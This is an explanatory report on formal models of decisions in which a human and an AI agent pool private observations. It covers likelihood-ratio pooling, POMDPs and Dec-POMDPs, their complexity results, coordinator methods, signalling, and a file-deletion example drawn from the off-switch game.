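# Formal models of decisions in which a human and an AI agent pool their observations

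## What problem do these models describe?

A human and an AI agent often have to make a decision together when each has information the other lacks. For example, a doctor has examined a patient, and a diagnostic program has processed the patient's whole record. "AI agent" here means any software system that recommends or takes actions, from a diagnostic program to a self-driving car. Researchers in decision theory, game theory, control theory and machine learning have built formal models of these decisions. Each model specifies what each party can observe, what each can do and how good every possible outcome is. Researchers can then calculate how the pair should act and how much worse they do by acting differently.

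The models share a few terms, which the medical case can illustrate. The *state* is the fact about the situation that affects the outcome, in this case whether the patient has a particular disease. Neither party sees the state, but each gets an *observation*, which is evidence that is more likely in some states than in others. The doctor feels a swelling, and the AI detects a pattern in ten years of blood tests. Each of these is a *private observation* until the party that made it shares it with the other. An *action* is anything a party can do about the situation, such as treating the patient, waiting or ordering a scan. The *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action given the actual state. Treatment scores well if the patient has the disease and badly if the patient is healthy, because the drug has side effects.

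A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state, based on everything a party has seen. If there are only two states, one number is enough, such as a 43% chance of disease. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a party does after each possible history of its observations and actions. Unlike a plan such as "scan on Monday, operate on Tuesday", a policy also covers what happens if Monday's scan is clear.

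Current research uses almost the same elements. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) write Y for the state, H for what the physician knows and A for the AI system's signal. They look for a rule that maps each pair (H, A) to the decision with the smallest expected loss, where loss is reward with the sign reversed. H and A can be just probability estimates or much richer information.

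### Pooling two findings

Suppose that 20% of patients with these complaints have the disease. The doctor's finding is three times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, and the AI agent's finding is four times as likely. Statisticians call these numbers likelihood ratios. To update a probability with one, they convert the probability to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and convert the result back to a probability (Deeks and Altman, 2004, *Diagnostic tests 4*). In the paper's example, more than 40 pack-years of smoking (packs a day times years) has a likelihood ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 69%.

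A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rest is multiplication.

| Evidence | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.25 | 20% |
| Doctor's finding only | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| AI agent's finding only | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Both findings | 0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3 | 75% |

The pooled figure is higher than either individual one. Averaging 43% and 50% would give about 46%, which is too low, because each figure already reflects the low starting probability and averaging treats it as evidence against the disease.

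Whether any of this matters to the patient depends on where treatment becomes worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the answer in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as a formula:

treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

The benefit is how much better off treatment makes an ill patient, and the harm is how much worse off it makes a healthy one. (Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula double-counts when doctors define the disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot.) If the benefit is 2 units and the harm 3, the threshold is 60%. At a probability p of disease, the expected gain from treating is 2p − 3(1 − p). This is −0.86 given the doctor's finding alone, −0.5 given the AI agent's alone and +0.75 given both.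 The pair is therefore right to treat, although neither member would do so alone.

The effect is larger when the disease is rare. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, where a physician and an AI system each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, which would seldom justify treatment, and two flags raise it to 83.1%.

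Both calculations assume that the two findings are independent given the true state, and multiplying 3 by 4 is valid only if they are. This means that among ill patients, those who show the doctor's finding are no more likely than the others to show the AI agent's, and the same holds among healthy patients. Across all patients, the two findings can still tend to occur together, because both are more common in the ill. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls conditional independence a strong assumption, and the simplest one available when the existing studies have evaluated each test only in isolation. If a reference test later reveals who was ill, analysts can check the assumption against data, as *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains. The assumption would fail if the record that the AI agent reads already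 contained the doctor's notes on the swelling. The two findings would then be partly the same evidence, and 75% would be too high.

### When decisions follow one another

The problem so far involves a single decision, but most medical treatment involves a series of them. The doctor prescribes something, the patient improves or doesn't, new symptoms appear, and the next decision starts from the patient's new condition. Such problems are called sequential. Besides producing an immediate reward, an action in a sequential problem can change the state and what the human or the AI observes next.

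The basic model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

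"Markov" refers to a restriction on T and R. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the forecast. If the history does matter (a patient who has relapsed twice responds differently), the modeller has to put it into the state. The decision-maker wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted:

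expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, which can represent impatience or the chance that the process continues for another step.

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker always knows the current state, but a doctor does not. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Treatment planning in medicine is an established use, which the textbook chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists alongside robot navigation and spoken dialogue systems.

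Reacting to the latest observation alone would be a poor policy here. A fever on the first day and a fever after a week of antibiotics call for different responses, so the decision-maker needs some memory. The POMDP's form of memory is the belief. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

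The sum forecasts the probability that the patient is now in state s′, before the new observation is taken into account. It adds up, over every state s the patient might have been in, the old belief b(s) times the probability that the action led from s to s′. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that make the decision-maker's observation more likely. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

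Suppose that a week of treatment cures 60% of ill patients and that healthy patients stay healthy. For the patient whom the pair treated at a belief of 75%, the forecast probability of disease before any new examination is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. Suppose also that 80% of those still ill have a fever, as do 20% of the rest for unrelated reasons. If the patient has a fever, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for "ill" and 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 for "healthy". The denominator is their sum, 0.38, so the new belief is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. That is just above the threshold, so treatment continues. Without a fever, the belief would have fallen to about 10%. The one-shot calculation needed no forecast step because the patient's condition did not change between the findings, so the update only required multiplying odds.

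The decision-maker needs to remember only this number. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is correct, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the forecast or raise the expected reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. Two identical reports move the belief from 50% to 85% and then to 97%, and the decision-maker can forget the reports. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states, and solving such problems exactly is hard.

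### What an observation is worth

In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking solely for the information it provides. Suppose the AI agent has reported, the belief that the patient is ill stands at 50%, and the doctor can examine the patient before anyone decides on treatment. The examination turns up the finding in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, which keeps the ratio at three. Without an examination, the best choice is to withhold treatment, for a gain of zero. With one, the finding appears with 40% probability, which raises the belief to 75%, and treatment then gains 0.75 units. Otherwise the belief falls to 33% and the doctor withholds treatment. The examination is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 units.

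If the delay and discomfort of the examination amount to a loss of 0.12 units, the examination is worthwhile whenever the belief is between 40% and about 71%. Outside that range the doctor should skip it, withholding treatment below the range and treating above it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* calls the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper limit the "test-treatment" threshold.

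Without the AI agent's report, the belief starts at 20%, and the examination can raise it to at most 43%, which is still below the treatment threshold. The same examination has no value here because it cannot change the decision. The value of the doctor's private observation therefore depends on what the AI agent has seen, so one cannot value the two parties' information separately and add up the results.

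A POMDP needs no special machinery for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. In their example, a robot in an office building loses time when it stops to ask for directions, and it learns that a corridor is a dead end when it crashes into the wall. A trial course of antibiotics is a medical equivalent, because the patient's response is evidence about the diagnosis.

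### Two choices that separate the models

All these calculations assume a single decision-maker who has both findings. In a clinic, the doctor has one finding and the other is in a computer. Anyone modeling the pair has to specify what information passes between them and who acts.

The two parties can share raw observations, predictions or proposed actions, or they may see only each other's behaviour. In the running example, the doctor's decision depends on which of these the AI agent shares. If it shares its raw finding, the doctor can reach a belief of 75%. If it shares only its prediction of 50%, the doctor can still reach 75%, provided the doctor knows that the AI agent started from 20%, because a rise in odds from 0.25 to 1 implies a likelihood ratio of four. If it shares only its proposed action, the doctor learns nothing, because the AI agent proposes no treatment at a belief of 50%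 and would have proposed the same had it found nothing. The doctor then stays at 43% and withholds treatment from a patient whom the pair should treat.

Published models make the two choices differently. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022), the human's observation goes to the AI agent, which acts. The paper's introductory example is a self-driving car that has failed to notice another car that a person can see. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), raw information flows the other way. An algorithm selects some features of the case and shows them to a human, who makes the decision and may also have private information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the decision-maker receives two predictions, each with a normally distributed error, and the difficulty is that nobody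 knows exactly how accurate the AI's prediction is.

Two further models are sequential and leave the final action to the human. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), the human sees the full state at each step, while the AI system's view may be degraded. The system proposes a set of actions, and the human picks one of them. *When not to help* (2025) uses a POMDP in which much of the hidden state describes the human. The AI assistant sees the task and whether each of the human's decisions was correct, but not how engaged the person is or how ready to take advice. It has to choose when to offer help based only on what it can observe.

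When the human and the AI agent each act on observations the other cannot see, neither can decide well from a belief about the patient alone, so the problem needs a decentralised model.

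## What changes when one decision-maker becomes two?

Suppose a doctor chooses a patient's drugs each morning and an AI agent adjusts the infusion pump through the night. The doctor has examined the patient, the AI agent has hourly sensor readings, and the patient's recovery depends on what both of them do. The standard model for such a pair is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the two-party version by these components:

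- a finite set S of states, including a known starting state;
- two sets of actions, A₁ for the human and A₂ for the AI agent;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that actions a₁ and a₂ together lead from state s to state s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is a single number that both parties receive;
- two sets of observations, Ω₁ and Ω₂;
- an observation function O, where O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) is the probability that the human then observes o₁ while the AI agent observes o₂;
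- a horizon, which is the number of steps.

A Dec-POMDP has two sets of actions and two sets of observations where a POMDP has one of each, but it still has only one state and one reward. O assigns a probability to each pair of observations, so the two parties' observations need not be independent given the state, although they had to be when we multiplied likelihood ratios.

A *joint policy* is a pair of rules, δ₁ for the human and δ₂ for the AI agent. If h₁ is everything the human has observed so far and h₂ is everything the AI agent has observed, their actions are δ₁(h₁) and δ₂(h₂). A single decision-maker with all the information would choose both actions using both h₁ and h₂, but here each rule can use only one of them. The human and the AI agent can agree on their rules before either has observed anything, but after that they have to act separately.

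The best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists study the same model as a common-payoff partially observable stochastic game. An assistance game also has a common payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on.

### Each party has to predict the other

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example has one step. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers, say a human and a robot, each receive a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. Each then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and they lose points if they choose different doors.

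Suppose the human's signal points left, so the human now believes with 80% probability that the victim is on the left. In a POMDP, that belief would be enough to choose a door, but here the score also depends on where the robot goes. The probability that the robot's signal also points left is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A human who enters the left door therefore has a 32% chance of ending up alone if the robot follows its signal, and no chance of it if the robot always enters the left door.

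The human therefore needs a joint belief about the victim and the robot's signal, and also needs to know the robot's rule. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) describes the general requirement as two appraisals, one of the past (the current state and what the others have observed) and one of how the others will act in future. If everyone's rules are known, Bayes' rule supplies both. If they aren't, the human has to guess what the robot believes about the human's own signal, the robot has to guess what the human believes about that guess, and so on. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary of the past is enough for someone in this position.

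Even with known rules, the usual way of solving a POMDP, *dynamic programming*, fails. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards, using the results from each step to find the best action for every belief one step earlier. This relies on the expected future reward from a given belief being the same however the decision-maker got there. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that this no longer holds with several controllers. From the human's point of view, the expected future reward depends on the rules the AI agent used in the past as well as those it will use later, so the best action after one history cannot be worked out on its own.

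The rescue example also shows that accurate private information can be useless when the penalty for splitting up is large. If both rescuers follow their signals, they enter the right door together 64% of the time, enter the wrong one together 4% of the time, and split up the other 32%. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, this earns 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36 on average, the most any pair of rules can earn. With a penalty of 20 and equally accurate signals, the same behaviour earns −0.4. The rescuers then do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which earns zero on average.

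### If the two parties share everything

Suppose instead that the rescuers tell each other what they have seen. Their signals agree 68% of the time, and the door they indicate is then right with probability 94%. When the signals disagree, both doors are equally likely, and the rescuers can choose either, as long as they choose the same one. They earn 6.0 whatever the penalty for splitting, because they never split.

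The same reasoning applies to any Dec-POMDP in which both parties share every observation immediately, without error and without any reward penalty. Both then always know the combined history, h₁ and h₂ together. If a single decision-maker could use a rule to turn this history into a pair of actions, the human and the AI agent can each use the same rule to choose their own action. Conversely, a single decision-maker can follow any pair of rules by taking both actions. Transitions and rewards don't depend on who takes the actions, so the best achievable expected reward is the same in both problems.

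The single decision-maker's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each observation is a pair (o₁, o₂), each action is a pair (a₁, a₂), and one belief about the state is enough to choose an action. The parties don't have to report their actions, because each can work out what the other did if it knows the other's history and decision rule. They do need to agree in advance on how to break ties, as the rescuers must when their signals conflict.

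The value of this POMDP is the pooled optimum, which no pair with private observations can exceed. A single decision-maker who sees everything can follow any joint policy the pair could, because it can ignore h₂ when choosing the human's action and h₁ when choosing the AI agent's. Compared with the pooled optimum, the rescuers lose 0.64 when the penalty is 2 and the full 6.0 when it is 20.

### What prevents full sharing

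One obstacle is delay. Mahajan and Mannan list the standard cases: each party learns the other's observations and actions k steps late, the parties exchange everything every k steps, or they never exchange anything. A doctor who reads the pump's log each morning is an example of exchange every k steps. Between exchanges, each party still has private observations and has to predict what the other will do.

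Communication can also use up resources, such as a nurse's time or a doctor's attention. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, add a communication cost for each exchange, and the pair maximises total reward minus the total of these costs. For the rescuers, sharing is worth at most 0.64 when the penalty is 2, so they should stay silent if the communication cost is higher than that.

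Messages may be too short to carry everything, but this does not always matter. If the human rescuer announces one signal and both then enter the door it indicates, the pair earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.0, which is the pooled optimum. One bit from the human is enough because the two signals are equally reliable, so the robot's signal could never justify overruling the human's. In most problems, a short message does lose something. For example, a doctor who can only tick "swollen" or "not swollen" cannot report the degree of swelling.

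Some knowledge is hard to put into a message. Amato, Schurr and Picciano, in *Towards Realistic Decentralized Modeling for Use in a Real-World Personal Assistant Agent Scenario*, worked on software agents that would help American agencies coordinate their monitoring of space. They observe that much of the important knowledge is not in any database but in the minds of individuals or the institutional knowledge of a team. They considered the Dec-POMDP but found it unsuitable because the agencies' agents would have had only limited knowledge of the full problem. Solution methods typically require someone to know every probability and reward in advance and to compute all the rules centrally.

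### How much harder the problem becomes

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. NEXP, a much larger class, contains problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if finding one takes longer. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The results below concern whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a finite horizon.

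| Model | Who decides, and on what information | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One decision-maker who sees the state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One decision-maker with imperfect observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Two parties whose observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two parties whose observations may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete |

Bernstein and colleagues proved the two NEXP results for horizons shorter than the number of states. The first two rows come from earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so a polynomial-time method for solving every POMDP remains possible in theory, although few expect one. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no such method can exist for Dec-POMDPs.

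If the two parties in a Dec-MDP shared their observations, they would know the state, and the problem would become an MDP. Dividing the information between two parties is therefore enough to move a problem from the easiest class in the table to the hardest.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a decision problem for two parties. The puzzle has an enormous board, a set of tile types and rules about which types can be neighbours. Each party sees one of two randomly drawn squares and names a tile for it. They incur a penalty if their answers differ for the same square or break the rules for adjacent ones. Neither party knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they answer from a single legal tiling of the whole board that they agreed on beforehand. Deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the puzzle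 has a solution, which was already known to be NEXP-complete.

A pair with private observations has far fewer policies to choose from than a single decision-maker who sees both parties' observations and chooses both actions. Suppose each party has two actions and two possible observations per step, and acts three times, first with no observation, then after one, then after two. Each party can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic rules, and the pair has 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint policies. The single decision-maker has four possible pairs of observations and four pairs of actions per step, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories and 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, policies.

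The single decision-maker never has to search through joint policies. It works backwards from the last step, comparing four pairs of actions in each situation. Counting past actions as well as observations, there are at most 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 situations, which makes at most 1,092 comparisons. Its choice in one situation never changes the best choice in another situation at the same step. With two separate parties, however, changing what the doctor does after two days of fever can change the AI agent's best action after every history it might have had by then. In general, the pair therefore has to compare whole joint policies, of which there are over a billion with four steps and more than four quintillion with five.

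These are worst-case results, and some restricted problems are easier. If both parties see the full state, the problem becomes an MDP with joint actions. Amato and colleagues describe a less drastic restriction, in which each party sees its own part of the state perfectly and cannot affect the other's part or what the other observes. The two then interact only through the reward, and the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but far below NEXP. Few medical cases would qualify, since a doctor and an AI agent who treat the same patient affect the same state.

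### Planning from what both parties know

Many pairs share some of their information, and Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how to use this. In their model, each party has its own memory and can also read a shared one. After every step, both add some of what they have seen and done to the shared memory, following a fixed protocol, and nothing ever leaves it. Its contents are their common information. The method then replaces the two parties with one imaginary planner, the *coordinator*, and proceeds as follows:

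1. The coordinator reads the common information. It does not see either party's private observations.
2. It issues each party a *prescription*, which is a table listing an action for every private observation that the party might have.
3. Each party looks up its actual private observation in the table and takes the action listed there.
4. The parties add to the shared memory, and the coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule. This belief covers the state and both parties' private observations.

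A coordinator's plans cover exactly the same joint policies as the parties' own rules, so they earn the same rewards. Each party's rule chooses an action based on the common information and that party's private observations. For any given common information, the rule is therefore a table from private observations to actions, which is a prescription. Conversely, any plan for issuing prescriptions tells each party what to do in every case, so it gives each party a rule. No one has to act as the coordinator in practice, because both parties know the common information and the plan, and each can work out its own prescription.

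The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a perfect memory, so its problem is a POMDP and dynamic programming works again. The hidden state consists of the original state and the private observations, and each action is a pair of prescriptions.

The rescuers can serve as a one-step example, with the penalty for splitting at 2. Suppose a dispatcher radios both of them before they go in. Either a neighbour saw the victim on the left, which puts the probability of "left" at 90%, or there is no news, which leaves it at 50%. The private signals are still 80% accurate. Each rescuer has four possible prescriptions (always left, always right, follow the signal, do the opposite), so there are 16 pairs for each radio message. These three are the ones that matter most:

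| Prescriptions | Expected score with no news | Expected score after the neighbour's report |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their own signals | 5.36 | 5.36 |
| One follows its signal, the other enters left | 2.00 | 6.48 |
| Both enter left | 0.00 | 8.00 |

The coordinator should tell both rescuers to follow their signals if there is no news, and to enter the left door if there is a report. It knows which case it is in, so it can solve the two separately, evaluating 16 + 16 = 32 pairs of prescriptions. A direct search would compare 256 pairs of complete rules, because each rescuer's rule covers four combinations of message and signal, which gives each rescuer 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Nayyar and colleagues use the same counts to introduce the method.

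The coordinator's solution still earns less than the pooled optimum. If both private signals point right after the neighbour's report, together they lower the probability of "left" to 36%, and both rescuers should enter the right door. But neither rescuer knows that the other's signal agrees with its own, so both go left. A decision-maker who saw both signals would earn 8.56 instead of 8.

In problems with many steps, the computation the method needs depends on how much information remains private. A party with four possible private observations and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions, so two such parties have 6,561 pairs at every step. If the parties share everything with a one-step delay, each party's private information is only its latest observation, and the number of prescriptions stays the same however long the process runs. If they never share anything, their private histories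 keep growing, and so does the number of prescriptions. The coordinator then observes nothing, and its belief is a distribution over the state and both complete histories, called the *occupancy state*. For the original rescuers, before they act, it has eight entries, such as 0.32 for "victim left, both signals left" and 0.08 for "victim left, only the human's signal left".

### When an action is also a message

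Economists studied such pairs before control theorists did. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* between the 1950s and the 1970s to analyse organisations whose members share a goal but have different information. Mahajan and Mannan trace the study of decentralised decisions to Marschak and Radner's work on static problems and Hans Witsenhausen's work on dynamic ones. In a static team, no member's action affects what another member observes. The rescuers are a static team, but the doctor and the infusion pump are not, because the night's dosing affects what the doctor finds in the morning.

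In 1968 Witsenhausen published an example that shows how much difference a second decision-maker makes. With one common choice of numbers, x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x exactly and can shift it by any amount u, for a penalty of 0.04u². The second controller sees the shifted number through noise with standard deviation 1 and has to guess the shifted number, for a penalty equal to the square of the error. Both controllers want to minimize the total penalty.

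If the first controller does nothing, the second one's best guess has an expected cost of about 0.96. If the first controller shifts x to zero, guessing is trivial, but the shift has an expected cost of 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best pair of linear rules, where each controller multiplies what it sees by a constant, also has an expected cost of about 0.96. A cruder strategy does much better. The first controller moves x to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative, and this shift has an expected cost of about 0.40. The second controller can almost always tell 5 from −5 despite the noise, so its error adds almost nothing.

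The first controller's shift works as a message, which control theorists call *signalling*. A single controller who remembered x would not need it, because it could leave x alone and still guess correctly. Tavafoghi and colleagues explain that the example mattered because linear rules are optimal for a single controller in problems of this kind, with normal noise and quadratic costs, and Witsenhausen showed that this fails for two controllers even in a very simple case. Signalling also tends to make the optimisation non-convex, so a search that only makes small improvements can get stuck.

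A doctor who orders an unusual test signals something about the examination to an AI agent that reads the order, provided the AI agent knows when the doctor orders such tests. Choosing a rule for when to order the test then means weighing what the test does for the patient against the information the order gives the AI agent.

Whether signalling is useful depends on the *information structure*, which specifies who knows what, and when. In a *quasi-classical* structure, also called partially nested, anyone whose situation depends on another party's action also knows everything that party knew when it acted. Signalling then has no purpose because the receiver already has the information. Nayyar and colleagues note that for linear systems with normal noise and quadratic costs, a quasi-classical structure guarantees that a linear rule (possibly with a constant added) is optimal for the whole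 team. Any other structure is *non-classical*. Witsenhausen's example is non-classical because the second controller faces the result of the first one's shift without knowing x. The doctor and the pump would have a quasi-classical structure if the doctor received the full overnight log before each morning's decision and the AI agent received the doctor's findings before each night.

### Communication patterns that keep planning feasible

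Liu and colleagues asked in 2026 which information structures allow efficient planning when the parties can also choose what to communicate. In their model, some sharing happens automatically, and the parties can share more by accepting a penalty. Even if they share everything, they still have to solve a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard. Liu and colleagues therefore assume throughout that the parties' combined observations are informative, meaning that any two different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. Earlier work had shown that, under this assumption, a single decision-maker can plan in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

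For two or more parties, it isn't enough. If the automatic sharing leaves a non-classical structure, finding a nearly optimal policy remains PSPACE-hard, because the penalty for communicating may be too high for the parties to repair the structure that way. If the automatic sharing is quasi-classical, the parties' choices about communication can still make the structure non-classical. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that prevent this and prove that the problem is hard in general if any one of them is missing.

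The most practical condition is that the decision to communicate must depend only on common information, although what the parties then share can be private. A doctor and an AI agent could exchange full records every evening, or whenever a monitor they can both see passes some level. An alarm that the AI agent raises only when its own private readings look bad would break the condition, because the agent's silence would also carry information. The pair may well do better with such an alarm, but planning becomes NP-hard if such rules are allowed, so finding the best rule for the alarm is hard in general.

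The other two conditions are more technical. Later decisions must not depend on actions that had no effect on the state, because the parties could otherwise use those actions as a code. Also, the parties' observations must still distinguish between any two beliefs about the state when any one party is left out.

When all three conditions hold, Liu and colleagues can convert the problem into one where the coordinator's belief does not depend on the rules the parties followed earlier, so planning no longer requires going through all the possible past rules. For several examples that meet the conditions, they prove that planning takes quasi-polynomial time.

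### Pairs that neither party can improve alone

When the best joint policy is too hard to find, researchers often settle for a weaker form of optimality. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, distinguish two kinds. Let J(δ₁, δ₂) be the expected total reward when the two parties follow rules δ₁ and δ₂. The pair is *globally optimal* if no other pair has a higher J. It is *person-by-person optimal* if neither party can raise J by changing only its own rule. In game theory, such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of a game with a common payoff.

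Every globally optimal pair is also person-by-person optimal, since a change by one party that raised J would produce a better pair. The reverse is false, as the rescuers without a dispatcher show. When the penalty for splitting is 20 and both follow their signals, their expected score is −0.4. If the human alone switches to always entering the left door, they split 50% of the time instead of 32%, and the expected score drops to −7. The same happens if the robot alone switches. Although the rescuers have no conflict of interest and each knows the other's rule, neither can improve the score alone. They would earn zero if they both switched to always entering the same door.

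Person-by-person optimal pairs are popular because they are much easier to find. One party keeps its rule fixed while the other works out its best response, and they alternate until neither changes its rule. Each round is a single-agent problem because a partner with a fixed rule is part of the environment. The expected reward never falls between rounds, but different starting rules can lead to different final pairs.

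Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each party chooses a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts by choosing a 90% of the time. Either party then earns an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 by choosing a and −8.4 by choosing b, so both settle on a and earn 2 instead of 6.

Their remedy is to make the search temporarily risk-seeking. It averages an exponential function of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves, which gives high rewards much more weight. If the function is eʳ for a reward r, b scores about 40 in the same starting position and a scores about 7, so the search moves to b and reaches 6. The algorithm gradually returns to the ordinary average before it finishes. It also limits how much each party can remember, which keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the model.

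Sinha and colleagues report results close to the best known ones on several standard test problems. They prove only that the algorithm converges to a joint policy that neither party can improve alone, and such a policy may be far from the best one.

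## What is the pair trying to achieve?

This report has so far defined the best joint policy as the one with the highest expected total reward. Most of these models use that goal, but people who evaluate a human and an AI agent working together also measure how far the pair falls short of what its information would allow, whether it outperforms its better member working alone, how quickly it learns, and how much of the human's time it takes. The same pairs can rank differently on these measures.

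### The File Deletion game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a human who wants to delete some files with an AI agent's help. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI agent has some code for the job and has checked its type, which the human doesn't know. Legacy code works only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both parties the same payoff:

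| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The AI agent moves first and can run the code, drop the task or ask the human, who then says yes or no. Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code earns zero.

If the AI agent has to decide alone, running legacy code earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and running modern code earns (−5 + 5)/2 = 0. It therefore runs legacy code and may as well drop modern code. If the human decides alone, running unknown code earns (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on version 1.0 and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on version 2.0, so the human agrees only on version 2.0. In the best pair without messages, the AI agent runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, and the human again agrees only on version 2.0. A single decision-maker with both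 observations would run the code only when it is compatible.

| Who decides | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Human alone | 0 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Best pair without messages | 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Pooled optimum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.00 |

The pair cannot reach an average payoff of 2 without messages. To do so, it would have to run each type of code on one version and not on the other, so the human would have to decide for both types. The AI agent would then ask every time, and the human could not tell which type the question was about. The least harmful mistake is to run legacy code on version 2.0, which lowers the payoff by 1 in a quarter of cases and reduces the average to 1.75.

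One bit from the AI agent closes the gap. If it reports "legacy" or "modern" and leaves the decision to the human, the human knows everything that matters and the pair earns 2. One bit from the human would work equally well, with the AI agent deciding.

### How the measures disagree

Suppose a designer can choose among three AI agents for this job. The first cannot check the code, the second is the one in the game, and the third can check both the code and the operating system. None of them can send messages.

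| What the AI agent can check | Pair's payoff | Shortfall from pooled optimum | Gain over better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Code type | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Code type and version | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pair earns the highest payoff with the third agent. The second agent ranks last on closeness to the pooled optimum, below even an agent that knows nothing, because a pair with more information can lose more by failing to share it. But it ranks first on complementarity, because the third agent does equally well without the human.

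For a fixed problem with fixed members, the three measures always give the same ranking, since the pooled optimum and the better member's payoff are then constants. The rankings can differ when someone compares different tasks, AI agents or people. The shortfall measures how much the pair could gain by communicating better, and the gain over the better member indicates whether it is worth having two decision-makers. Neither measures the outcome itself, such as whether the files get deleted.

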